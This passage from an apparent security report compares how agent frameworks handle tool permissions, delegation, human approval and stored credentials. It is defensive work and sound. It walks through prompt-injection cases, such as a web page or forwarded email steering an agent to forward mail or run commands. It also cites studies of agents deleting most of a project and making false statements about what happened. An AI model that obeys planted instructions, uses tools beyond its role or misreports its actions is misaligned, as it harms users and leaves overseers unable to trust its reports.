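Web addresses are harder to check because a tool can end up somewhere other than the address it requested. OSV's *CVE-2026-62240* (2026) explains that CrewAI's new function checked an address once and returned it unchanged, so a redirect could still take the tool to an internal machine. CrewAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix for redirects in version 1.15.1, from 26 June. Version 1.15.12 added a tool for reading arbitrary addresses. Version 1.15.17, from 19 August, goes further than the earlier fix by checking every redirect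 and the machine that the tool actually connects to. It seems the sensible minimum for agents that fetch web pages.

CrewAI added a missing path check to its file writer tool on 23 March 2026, in version 1.11.1. OSV's *CVE-2026-37007* (2026), the public entry for a flaw of that kind in the same tool, appeared on 27 August with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. An operator who waited for the public entry before upgrading would have gone five months without the fix.

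Setting the environment variable CREWAI_TOOLS_ALLOW_UNSAFE_PATHS to true disables path checks for every CrewAI tool in the process and, despite the variable's name, disables address checks too. For example, if a developer sets it so that a team's writer agent can save reports on a shared drive, the researcher agent in the same process can also fetch internal addresses. CrewAI recommends setting a base folder instead, which affects only one tool. It also offers a second variable, CREWAI_TOOLS_FORCE_SAFE_PATHS, that stops anyone from using the first. Operators who host other people's agents should set the second variable.

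### Making the builder name the danger

By contrast, some risky features in LangChain don't work until the builder sets an option whose name describes the risk, such as "allow_dangerous_requests" for tools that send web requests. The concern is the same one CrewAI ran into. LangChain warns that an older component can request arbitrary addresses, including internal ones, and tells builders to control who can run it and what network it can reach.

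Another option is LangChain's "allow_dangerous_deserialization". Deserialisation turns stored data back into working objects, and the danger here comes from pickle, a format that smolagents now disables by default. *Allow passing allow_dangerous_deserialization when loading LLM chain*, a 2024 change to LangChain's code, explains that the option is meant to stop pickle loading from happening without the user noticing. It also reports that some model connectors, including the one for Databricks, wouldn't start without the option, and that an existing function for loading saved applications had no way to pass it on. Saved applications that used those connectors broke until LangChain added a way to do so.

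A flag like this has two advantages over CrewAI's variable. It sits in the code next to the feature it affects, where a reviewer can search for the word "dangerous", and it doesn't unlock unrelated tools. Its weakness is that setting it only acknowledges the danger and restricts nothing. A developer who copies an example with the flag already set has acknowledged very little. The flag also treats a file the developer saved last week the same as a file a stranger sent, although the danger of loading a file depends on where it came from.

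A flag only covers dangers that the maintainers have recognised. LangChain has a separate function, "load", for data in its own format, which used to read secrets from environment variables by default. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* describes how a flaw in the matching save function let outside data pass as a LangChain object, which could put an API key in the result when loaded. LangChain fixed the flaw and also changed two defaults, although both changes can break existing applications. "Load" no longer reads secrets unless the builder asks for them, and it creates only objects on an allowlist, which by default covers the core package.

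### Allowlists and blocklists

An allowlist permits only the tools and data listed on it, while a blocklist permits everything except what is listed. A missing entry on an allowlist makes a legitimate action fail, so a user complains, but a missing entry on a blocklist has no visible effect until an attacker finds the gap.

Filters for shell commands have the same gap as Semantic Kernel's filter. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports a survey of open-source coding and computer-use agents by the security company Adversa AI. The survey found that the filters of 10 out of 11 agents could miss harmful commands, because a filter checks a command as text, which the shell then interprets differently.

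Allowlists have to be narrow to be useful. Some older parts of LangChain called "load" with the allowlist set to "all". Vulners' *LangChain vulnerable to unsafe deserialization of attacker-controlled objects* notes that this allowed far more than those parts needed, though not arbitrary Python objects. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2564* lists credential disclosure among the possible results. LangChain is retiring the affected functions.

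An allowlist is practical for an agent that checks prices at five suppliers, but not for a general research agent, which has to open pages that nobody could list in advance. CrewAI's address check is therefore a blocklist of internal and private addresses. Running a general research agent on a network that can't reach internal machines is more dependable, because those machines stay protected even if the blocklist misses an address.

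### What a second agent inherits

A builder can tell what a single agent can reach from its tools, but when there are several agents, each can also use the tools of any other agent it can get to act. In the libraries, what one agent passes to another depends on the framework and sometimes on a setting. Li and colleagues did not test these libraries.

| Framework | Tools | What the second agent is told | Shared memory or state |
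|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | Each agent has its own list; allowing delegation adds two tools | The task, some context and the coworker's name | One memory for the whole crew, if memory is on |
| LangGraph, through Deep Agents | An automatic helper has filesystem tools | Only the task description, unless the builder chooses "fork" | Not established |
| Google ADK | Not established | The full conversation after a transfer; only structured input when the agent serves as a tool | Shared state between agents in a sequence |
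| AG2 | Not established | Not established | Shared files, if agents share one sandbox tool |

CrewAI turns delegation off by default. Its guide to customising agents says the setting "is now" False, which suggests it used to be on. But the quick start in CrewAI's *Collaboration* turns it on for every agent. Further down, the same page suggests turning it off for specialists, to keep them focused and prevent them from passing tasks back and forth forever. It doesn't mention security, which is at least as good a reason. With delegation on, a researcher agent without an email tool can ask an agent that has one to send a message. The second agent then uses its own permissions to carry out a request that may have come from a web page the first agent read.

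A planted instruction could also spread through memory, though more slowly. When a crew's memory is on, CrewAI extracts facts from each task's output, stores them, and adds the relevant ones to the prompts of later tasks. All agents in the crew share this memory unless one has its own. If the instruction survives extraction, it could reach an agent that never opened the page, perhaps in a later task. Builders can give the researcher a private part of the memory, and probably should if that agent reads the open web.

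Deep Agents calls its helper agents "isolated" by default. According to LangChain's reference, this means that a helper receives only the description of its task, which keeps its conversation short. The term doesn't mean that the helper has fewer permissions. LangChain gives the automatic general-purpose helper filesystem tools by default, and an early description of the package, mirrored by Ecosyste.ms, gave it every tool the main agent had. Developers can replace this helper by supplying one with the same name. Helpers inherit the main agent's approval settings, which is the safer choice, unless their own settings override them. The newer "fork" mode, still in beta, continues the main agent's conversation and so gives the helper much more context.

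In Google's ADK, how much of the conversation an agent can see depends on how another agent calls it. *Delegation & Transfer Control Reference*, the documentation of a third-party library for ADK, describes two ways. In a transfer, the second agent takes over and sees the full history, and by default it can pass control to its parent or peers. If the first agent calls the second as a tool, the first stays in charge and the second sees only the input it was given. Agents that ADK runs in sequence share one context and pass results through a common state. If an agent handles text from strangers, calling it as a tool exposes less of the conversation to it.

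Credentials tend to be available to the whole process rather than to a single agent. CrewAI's E2B tools, for example, take their key from an environment variable, and any other tool in the same process that can read environment variables can read that key, even if the agents have separate tool lists. A builder who wants to prevent a research agent from using a mail agent's password has to run the two agents in separate processes, or keep the password in a service that only the mail tool can call.

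### Tools that come from someone else

When a builder connects an MCP server, whoever runs or publishes the server supplies both the tools' code and their descriptions. The code carries the same supply-chain risk as other third-party software. A server on the builder's machine normally has the permissions of the account that starts it, and a remote server receives whatever the model puts in the parameters.

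The descriptions are a less familiar problem. They go into the model's input, where they can influence it even if it never calls the tool. A dishonest description could tell the model to include the contents of a certain file whenever it uses some other tool. The server can also change its descriptions or add tools after the builder has reviewed it. (OpenClaw's marketplace for skills has the same difficulty on a larger scale.)

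Builders can reduce the risk by pinning the server's version, permitting only the tools they need from it, and giving it its own credential. Connecting each server to a single agent also helps. In an example configuration from Docker, which publishes its own agent software, the researcher agent gets only an MCP server for web search, and other agents get the filesystem and shell tools. A malicious search server could still mislead the researcher, but the researcher has no shell for it to misuse.

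### A research-and-email team

Suppose a small firm wants to send its clients a weekly email about new products in their industry. A builder creates three agents in CrewAI: a researcher, a writer and a sender. In a hurry, the builder gives all three the same list of tools, turns on delegation as in the collaboration quick start, and turns on memory. The email tool comes from an MCP server that has the password to the firm's whole mailbox.

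| Agent | Quick version | What the role needs |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Web search, page reader, file reader, file writer, full mailbox, delegation | Web search and page reader |
| Writer | The same | No tools; the research notes arrive as text |
| Sender | The same | One function that sends the finished text to a fixed client list |

In the quick version, one malicious web page is enough to cause serious harm. If an attacker plants an instruction on the page to search the firm's mail and forward anything about prices, the researcher agent can comply on its own because it has the mailbox tool. The path checks don't prevent this because the attack never touches a file.

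Removing the mailbox tool from the researcher helps only if the developer also turns off delegation, since otherwise the researcher can ask the sender to do the forwarding. The team doesn't need delegation because CrewAI can run the tasks in a fixed order and pass each one the output of the last, as in the research, writing and editing example in its guide. The developer can also turn off memory or give the researcher a private part of it.

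The mail credential needs its own limits, separate from the tool's. LangChain's security policy advises builders to assume that a model may use a credential in any way its permissions allow. If the sender's password can also read and delete mail, giving the sender only one function still leaves a password for the entire mailbox within its reach. A send-only account with an address used only for this newsletter is worth the extra setup.

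The email function shouldn't take recipients as a parameter. If the model fills in the address, a planted instruction can change it, so the builder should put the client list in the function's code or in a file that the agents can't write to. The sender agent then has no decisions left to make, and ordinary code can replace it and send the email once the writer has finished, leaving two agents instead of three. The drawback is that nobody can tell the agents to copy in a new contact. If that matters, the function could accept names from an approved address book.

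Other teams will need agents with more access than these, and a read-only role is a reasonable place to start. *UK AISI's Deep Agent*, part of the Inspect framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, supplies research and planning helpers that can list, read and search files but not change them. Its general helper, however, inherits all the parent agent's tools. Read-only access is still risky when the same agent can open web pages, because the agent can send information out in the address of a page it requests. The newsletter researcher can also leak information this way, but it has no file or mail tools, so it has little to reveal besides its instructions and what it found online.

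A planted instruction could still make the researcher report a product recall that never happened. The writer would turn the false report into a clear paragraph. The function would then send it to the right clients from the right address, all without violating any tool restriction.

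## Deciding when a person is asked

Someone who read the newsletter before it went out might have caught the false product recall. Tool restrictions can't ensure that a paragraph is true or an action is wise, so frameworks also let a builder require a person's approval. The pause for approval can come during the agents' conversation, after a finished task, at a chosen point in a workflow, or before a single tool call, and its timing determines what the person can still prevent.

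### Where the pause goes

AutoGen 0.2 treats the person as a participant in the conversation. Each agent has a setting, "human_input_mode", that controls when it asks the person for input. With ALWAYS, the agent asks every time it receives a message. With TERMINATE, it asks only when the conversation is about to end, because a message signals the end or the agent has used up its automatic replies. With NEVER, it doesn't ask. The default depends on the class of agent: ALWAYS for UserProxyAgent, NEVER for AssistantAgent, and TERMINATE for ConversableAgent, the general class that the other two extend.

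In the share-price example, the user proxy runs the code, so under the defaults a person gets a chance to stop each program. But a builder can also make a code-running agent from the general class, as the documentation for AG2's older package does. Its examples for local and Docker execution set the mode to ALWAYS. A builder who copies one and leaves out that line gets the default, TERMINATE, and the agent runs each program it receives and asks a person only at the end.

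The easiest response to this prompt, pressing Enter on an empty line, lets the agent carry on. Typing a reply replaces the agent's automatic response, and typing "exit" ends the conversation. In AG2's sample log, the empty line produces the message "NO HUMAN INPUT RECEIVED", and then the code runs. Later in the log, one empty line lets both a shell command that installs a package and the Python program that uses it run.

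In CrewAI, if the builder sets "human_input" to True, the agent shows a person its answer at the end of a task and revises it in response to comments before the crew moves on. This would suit the newsletter's writer agent, but the review comes too late to stop anything the agent does during the task, such as sending an email.

In LangGraph, the builder calls the "interrupt" function at a chosen point in the workflow. LangGraph saves the state of the work and stops until someone answers and the application resumes it, which may be the next day if the builder has supplied durable storage. On resuming, LangGraph reruns the interrupted step from its beginning, so if the step sent an email before the pause, it sends a second one afterwards. The pause therefore belongs before the action, in a step that has changed nothing yet. Wang and colleagues write that in LangChain's version, a reviewer can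 approve the action, reject it, or edit its parameters. Editing lets the reviewer delete one wrong recipient, for example, without sending the agent back to the start.

The OpenAI Agents SDK, Google ADK and Microsoft Agent Framework let developers require approval for individual tools, using "needs_approval" in OpenAI's library, "require_confirmation" in Google's and "approval_mode" in Microsoft's Python edition. When the model calls a tool marked this way, the framework holds the call and passes it to the application, which has to show it to a person and return the answer. OpenAI's and Google's settings also accept a function in place of a fixed yes or no, so a developer can require approval for a $500 refund but not for a $5 one.

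Wang and colleagues note that Microsoft's framework can also escalate to a person when the agent's confidence is low. That may help with ambiguous requests, but it is a poor guard against prompt injection, because accepting a planted instruction does not necessarily lower the model's confidence.

### What happens if nobody sets anything

AutoGen 0.2 and AG2's older package ask for human input by default. The user proxy asks at every message, and the general agent asks at the end of the conversation. CrewAI, LangGraph and the three libraries with tool approvals can also ask a person, but this is off by default. The rows without a version describe how each feature was designed to work, so builders should confirm the default in the release they have installed.

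| Framework | Form of human involvement | If nothing is set | Version and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen 0.2 | Participant in the conversation | User proxy asks at every message; assistant never asks; general agent asks at the end | 0.2 series; 0.2.8 dates from January 2024 |
| AG2, older package | The same three modes | Same scheme as AutoGen 0.2; the code-execution examples set the mode explicitly | AG2 Classic, undated |
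| AG2, newer package | Not established | Not established | Check the installed release |
| CrewAI | Review of a finished task | No review | Check the installed release |
| LangGraph | Saved pause in the workflow | No pause, since the builder has to write one | Check the installed release |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Approval of a tool call | Unmarked tools run | Check the installed release |
| Google ADK | Approval of a tool call | Unmarked tools run | Check the installed release |
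| Microsoft Agent Framework | Approval of a tool call | Unmarked tools run | Check the installed release |

Library maintainers have a decent reason for leaving approval off, since they can't know whether an application will have a screen or anyone watching it. AutoGen 0.2 could ask for approval by default because its defaults were designed for a developer at a terminal. If a library paused before every tool call on a web server, the application would hang, and its builder would turn the pause off before learning what it was for.

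Ready-made programs do know where their user is, and several of them ask by default. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code used to request approval for every file write and shell command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several of its plans switched on 14 August to a mode in which a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and dangerous, reviews each one instead. (OpenClaw chose not to ask, for reasons that belong with the rest of its settings.)

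### What the person sees

AutoGen shows the person the proposed program itself, but the text of a program can be a poor guide to what it will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and in 31 of them an uninformative approval prompt was among the causes. One of their examples is a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but, if approved, runs whatever the script contains.

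The opposite problem is a hard-to-read prompt for a tiny change. When a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in one file, Codex asked for permission to run a chain of shell commands that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. Codex also offered to stop asking about that editing command in future, which would cover far more than this one-word edit.

Wang and colleagues found that products show reviewers anything from a bare "Allow this action?" to a full comparison of a file before and after the change. The most informative displays accompany file edits and whole plans, while the most frequent approvals, for single commands, usually show only the command. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report consistent findings in *Let the Agent Do It?*, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. People understood an agent mainly through the outputs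 and changes they could inspect, and were much less clear about how it used data behind the scenes.

When several agents work together, the person may see only one agent's account of another's work. In CrewAI, a human reviewer reads the final answer, which may rest on a researcher's notes and a coworker's summary of them. If a web page misled the researcher, the reviewer reads the misleading claim in clean prose, without seeing the page. Agents' accounts of their own actions are also unreliable. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and made false statements about events in 11%.

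A builder can avoid part of this by assembling the prompt from the held tool call instead of the model's description of it. For an email, the application should display the recipients, attachments and text that the function is about to use. The model's explanation can appear below, labelled as such.

### Delegated and unattended work

Suppose the newsletter's sender agent has an email tool marked as requiring a person's approval. If the researcher agent asks the sender to forward something, approval is still required because the sender uses the same tool. But if the builder registered the email function again for another agent and forgot to mark it, that agent can send email without approval.

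AutoGen configures human input per agent, so a request loses its human check when it moves from a user proxy to an agent set to `NEVER`. CrewAI configures it per task. When delegation is on, a coworker's actions take place inside that task, and the reviewer learns about them only if the answer mentions them.

LangChain's Deep Agents avoids this gap as long as no helper overrides the approval settings it inherits. OpenAI's, Google's and Microsoft's libraries are best checked with a short test in which a helper calls a harmless marked tool and the developer sees whether the application stops and shows the request to anyone. The same test can cover remembered approvals. If the application stores "always allow" for the whole session, a permission that a person gave the writer agent may also apply to the researcher agent, which reads the open web.

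Unattended work creates a different problem because nobody is there to give approval. An AutoGen agent set to ALWAYS will wait all night for input. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the same problem with asking before every file write and command, which prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. The usual remedy is to turn off the approval requests. AG2 sets the mode to NEVER in its example for YepCode, a hosted sandbox whose isolation provides some of the protection that human approval would. If a builder copies that line into an application that uses the local executor, nothing replaces that protection.

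A saved pause like LangGraph's works better, since the work can wait without keeping a program open. The application still has to notify someone, and it needs a rule for when no answer comes. It should treat an expired request as refused, for the same reason that it should not run code when the sandbox is missing. The details of a request can also change during the wait. For example, a client list may change between the evening an email is drafted and the morning someone approves it, so the application should show the current values and use exactly those.

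### How carefully people approve

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show that they approve carelessly, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so people evidently do object when they are asked about the direction of the work and have something to read.

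In a controlled test, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

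There are reasons to discount these figures. Anthropic published them to justify removing the prompts as a default, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been hastier from the start. Still, the refusal rate was only one in six at the beginning of a session, before testers could have tired much. That is so low that the figures would have to be discounted heavily to change the conclusion.

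In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers in August and September 2026 how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Sixty-four percent answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected tools, which can let planted instructions in and private data out.

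Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference too small to mean much. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do so than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more, though the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to files approved some of the riskiest actions less often, including destructive commands and access to secrets. The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, so the comparisons within it are more useful than the percentages.

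People can do considerably better than Anthropic's testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. The prompts described each action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount of money involved. That may explain some of the gap, but the tasks were too different to compare the two results directly.

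To try to improve on this, Yan also had some participants set standing rules before they started. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action (spending, sending, deleting and reading private data). They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They then blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who had no rules, and of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133 at the prompt. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, and the study doesn't explain why they were more permissive. But the results don't support the hope that people who see fewer prompts will automatically read each one more carefully.

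### How closed systems drift open

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, repeated clicking leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Products respond by offering to remember the answer. Each "always allow" removes a question unless the user restores it, which users rarely do. Wang and colleagues conclude that even systems that start closed become more open as approvals accumulate during a session. They found no product that shows how far the permissions have widened during a session, and only two, Cursor's administrator policy and OpenClaw, with any support for narrowing them.

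Their conclusion comes from product documentation, so it describes what the designs permit, not what users do. Anthropic's figures show that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands without a prompt, a share growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were extremely broad. For example, a rule allowing any command that starts with "python" in practice allows any program to run. 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

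This is drift across a population, and changes in who uses the product could explain some of it. A case in Zhong and colleagues' collection shows how it happens to one person. A Cursor user switched off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files. The protection stayed off, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

A remembered approval is also weak evidence of what the user wants. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated acceptance may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference, and that refusing one action doesn't mean rejecting the whole approach. A builder who adds an "always allow" button should make the permission expire when the task ends, restrict it to the exact tool and parameters, and list it where the user can revoke it.

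### An illustrative day of prompts

Suppose an agent system makes 60 tool calls per task and handles 20 tasks a day. If it asks about every call, someone has to answer 1,200 prompts a day, which takes 3 hours and 20 minutes at ten seconds each. Ten seconds seems reasonable, since Yan's participants averaged 142 seconds on 18 short prompts, or about eight seconds each. Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing after 50 prompts, and the reviewer would pass that number before the first task was over.

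Suppose that 5% of the calls can't be undone, such as sending a message, making a payment or deleting something without a backup. Asking only about those takes 60 prompts and ten minutes. The reviewer could spend a full minute on each and still save more than two hours.

Deciding when to ask a person depends on sorting the tool calls correctly. A builder can sort them in advance by marking tools, which works for a narrow function such as "send the newsletter". It fails for a shell tool, which can list a folder in one call and erase it in the next, so the builder has to require approval for all shell commands or none. Alternatively, a model can sort them. Yan tested one that assigned tools to categories such as deleting and spending. When a rule prohibited a category, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged in it and wrongly stopped 4% of those that didn't. When Yan sent the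 uncertain cases to a person, the first figure fell to 11% and the second rose to 7%.

The table applies those error rates to the example. It gives only a sense of scale, because the rates come from a test set with deliberately difficult tools and are measured per tool, while the example counts calls.

| Design | Prompts per day | Time at 10 seconds | Irreversible calls that run unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
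| Ask about everything | 1,200 | 3 h 20 min | 0 |
| Ask about the 5%, perfect sorting | 60 | 10 min | 0 |
| Ask about the 5%, sorting errors of 14% and 4% | about 97 | 16 min | about 8 |
| The same, with uncertain cases sent to a person | about 133 | 22 min | about 7 |

Even with a flawed sorter, the eight calls that nobody sees matter far more than the reviewer's time. A needless prompt quickly draws complaints, so the builder corrects the rule, but a missed call may be discovered only when a client asks about a strange email. Reading a random 20 of the day's calls that ran without a prompt would turn up one of the eight about once a week. It is better to log every call and start with the tools that can send, pay or delete. Few people seem to do this, since only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited agent actions.

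The sorting can also go out of date. A call to save a file is reversible until somebody connects the folder to a public website. Whoever adds a tool or changes where its output goes has to sort the affected calls again.

### Asking by default or isolating by default

The evidence above mostly supports the objection that approval by default trains people to accept, at least for prompts about individual commands. A sandbox gives the same protection on the thousandth command as on the first, and it can make many prompts unnecessary. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic as reporting that letting commands run freely inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

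But sandboxes can cause fatigue too. In 41 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the sandbox blocked legitimate builds and tests or left valuable files exposed inside it. When a command is blocked, some products offer to run it again outside the sandbox, and users who see that offer often enough turn the sandbox off. The sandbox also has no effect on an email tool that runs in the application.

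For files, one option relies less on either. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts or discards them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still awaiting the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer interactions with the user and matched the usual success rate. Measures like this make a smaller share of actions irreversible, which reduces prompts without relying on a model to guess which ones matter. They can't help once a program has read a password and sent it somewhere, so YoloFS still prompts the user before sensitive reads.

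Anthropic's alternative is to have a model review the agent's actions. In the test in which people refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, its classifier blocked 89%. That is a big difference, even allowing for the data being Anthropic's own. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate the model that judges it, and that no model can know what the user left unsaid. In a separate test with deliberately hostile actions, the classifier still missed 7% after improvements. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. This seems about right, because the classifier does better than a tired person at routine commands, but that doesn't justify letting payments through without human review.

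Asking a person also helps with problems other than security. Developers in Wu and colleagues' study most often said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), while only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Claude Code users also reject 39% of plans. These findings suggest asking once near the start, when the approach is still easy to change. Accepting a plan shouldn't authorise every later action, though, because the agent may encounter a planted instruction afterwards.

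Requiring approval before every tool call would therefore be a bad default for a library. A better default would be to refuse to run any tool that sends messages, makes payments or deletes data until the builder has stated whether it needs approval. This takes one line of code per tool and works on a server with no screen. It would irritate builders for about as long as AutoGen's Docker error does. Some would copy "no approval needed" from an example, but a reviewer could at least find that line in the code.

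The newsletter team needs only one approval a week. The person who gives it should see the finished text, the recipients taken from the held call, and a link to the source of each claim. If only one link supports a claim about a product recall, the approver can take a minute to check the manufacturer's site before the newsletter goes to 200 clients.

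## Running a framework as a standing service: the case of OpenClaw

Unlike the newsletter team, which works for a few minutes each week and then stops, a personal assistant runs all day, waiting for messages and starting jobs on a schedule. It keeps a control interface open, usually a web page with a programming interface behind it, so that someone can configure and command it while it runs. Anyone who gets into the control interface can give the agents orders directly, without tricking a model first.

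Running a framework continuously brings new defaults, including the network address where the service listens. The cautious choice is the loopback address, 127.0.0.1 or "localhost", which only programs on the same machine can reach. With 0.0.0.0, the service listens on every network the machine is connected to, which on a rented server usually includes the internet. The service also needs a rule about who must log in, and it has to store its passwords and keys because it runs unattended.

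### Trusting whatever runs on the same machine

An agent that browses the web can expose services that listen only on loopback, which developers often leave without a login because no other machine can reach them. In June 2026, Microsoft disclosed a flaw of this kind in AutoGen Studio, a web interface for trying out AutoGen agents. The development version had a new route for starting MCP servers, which let the caller specify the program to start. The login layer skipped this route on the assumption that the route would do its own checking, but the route checked only that the connection came from the same machine. An agent browsing the web from that machine would pass this check, as would code in any page it opened.

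The maintainers put the route behind the normal login and stopped accepting the program's name from the connection request. They did this before the route appeared in any packaged release, so the flaw affected only people who built AutoGen Studio from the development code. Turning on the login didn't protect them, because the route was exempt in every login mode.

Paperclip, an open-source program for running "zero-human companies" of agents, relied on the same assumption more openly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands*, its local mode listened on loopback and treated every request as an administrator's. In August 2026, Oasis Security reported that a web page open in the developer's own browser could send requests that Paperclip would accept this way. Version 0.3.1 fixes this by checking the host name in each request. Oasis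 also found that, in the mode that requires a login, new users could approve their own requests for a powerful key, and importing a company required less authority than creating one. Version 2026.416.0 lets only administrators import new companies.

Listening only on a loopback address keeps other machines out, but it doesn't block requests from a page that the owner's browser or agent has opened. Microsoft advises requiring a login on loopback too, and running the browsing agent under a different account from the developer's, or in a container or virtual machine.

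### OpenClaw's single trusted operator

OpenClaw is a useful case because its maintainers have written at unusual length about what they assume of the people who run it. Its operator talks to it through WhatsApp, Slack or another chat app. A long-running program called the Gateway receives the messages, runs the agents and serves the control page.

According to a 3 May 2026 copy of OpenClaw's security documentation, agents can run commands on the host without approval prompts by default. The documentation describes this as "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". The sandbox is also off by default, so a fresh installation runs the model's commands directly on the operator's machine, with the operator's permissions.

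The documentation justifies this with a trust model in which each Gateway has one trusted operator. Anyone who can log in to the Gateway or edit its configuration counts as that operator. Under this model, approval prompts would mostly ask people to confirm their own requests, often on a phone, where a shell command is hard to judge. The evidence in the previous section partly supports this reasoning, since people who see many approval prompts accept nearly all of them.

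But that evidence supported replacing prompts with isolation, and OpenClaw has neither by default. In the same documentation, the maintainers tell operators to "assume the model can be manipulated" and to design so that manipulation does limited damage. An unrestricted shell on the host is hard to reconcile with that advice. The maintainers' assumption about who sends the messages doesn't cover everything else the agent reads. They acknowledge that prompt injection doesn't need a stranger to message the bot, because a web page, an email or an attachment can carry the instruction.

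Suppose a freelancer installs OpenClaw on a laptop, connects a mailbox, and is the only person who can message the assistant. This setup meets every condition of the trust model. A client then forwards an email containing a planted instruction. When the freelancer asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the model follows the planted instruction and issues a command, which OpenClaw runs because it treats the command as a request from its trusted operator.

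The assumption also fails when several people share an assistant. If everyone in a Slack workspace can message one agent, each of them can direct its use of the same files, browser and accounts. OpenClaw's documentation says that keeping their conversations separate protects privacy but doesn't limit what anyone can make the agent do. It recommends separate Gateways for people who don't trust each other, ideally under separate system accounts or on separate machines.

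OpenClaw is much stricter about who can start a conversation. By default, when an unknown sender messages it directly, it replies with a pairing code instead of processing the message. The code expires after an hour unless the operator approves it. Only the owner can use the tools that change the Gateway's configuration or schedule jobs. A stranger's words can still reach the model as quoted text, because by default OpenClaw includes the stranger's message in the model's input when an approved person replies to it in a group. An operator can filter out this text with the "contextVisibility" setting.

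### Stored credentials

OpenClaw keeps its state in one folder in the operator's home directory. The documentation advises operators to assume that anything in this folder may hold secrets, including keys for model providers, WhatsApp credentials, the Gateway's token, and transcripts of past sessions, which can include passwords that someone pasted into a chat. It recommends full-disk encryption and file permissions that block access from other accounts on the machine.

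Neither measure restrains the agent. With the sandbox off, its commands run under the account that owns the folder, so the agent can follow a planted instruction to read it. The practical remedy is to give OpenClaw its own machine or system account and connect it only to accounts created for it.

The maintainers have blocked some less obvious ways to change OpenClaw's settings. OpenClaw ignores every environment variable beginning with "OPENCLAW_" in a workspace's settings file, so a downloaded project can't quietly reconfigure the Gateway. The agent's configuration tool also can't change the approval settings, and can edit only a short list of harmless ones. But an unrestricted shell command can presumably bypass the tool and edit the configuration file directly, as in the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested.

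### Did the Gateway ever listen on every address?

SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* (February 2026) reports that OpenClaw listened on 0.0.0.0 "out of the box", which exposed it to the public internet whenever its host machine was exposed. If the report is right about that default, the maintainers, rather than the operators themselves, exposed tens of thousands of people.

Most of the evidence is against it. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, written within days of the same events, states that OpenClaw listened locally by default and that the project recommended an encrypted tunnel for remote access. The May documentation also gives loopback as the default. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz's study for the security company Bitsight, describes a setup program that asked the operator to choose between loopback, the local network ("LAN") and Tailscale, a private network service.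 The LAN option meant 0.0.0.0, so an operator who picked it on a rented server would have put the control page on the internet, probably without intending to.

SecurityScorecard may have examined a prepared server image in which somebody had already made that choice. Its report suggests that insecure templates were circulating among hosting customers. Docker is another possible explanation, because it forwards a container's published ports along a path that ordinary firewall rules can miss, as OpenClaw's documentation warns. The configuration code in a January release would settle the matter, but for now loopback is the better-supported answer.

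The choice of address was only the first step towards exposure. According to Cruz, when an operator who had chosen "LAN" then opened the control page from outside, the page did not work over an unencrypted connection, and the error message included the name of a setting, "allowInsecureAuth", that would bypass the restriction. Other operators put a proxy, a server that receives outside requests and passes them on, in front of the Gateway. Every request then appeared to come from the Gateway's own machine, so the Gateway could treat outside requests as local.

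### Login, sandbox and approvals by release

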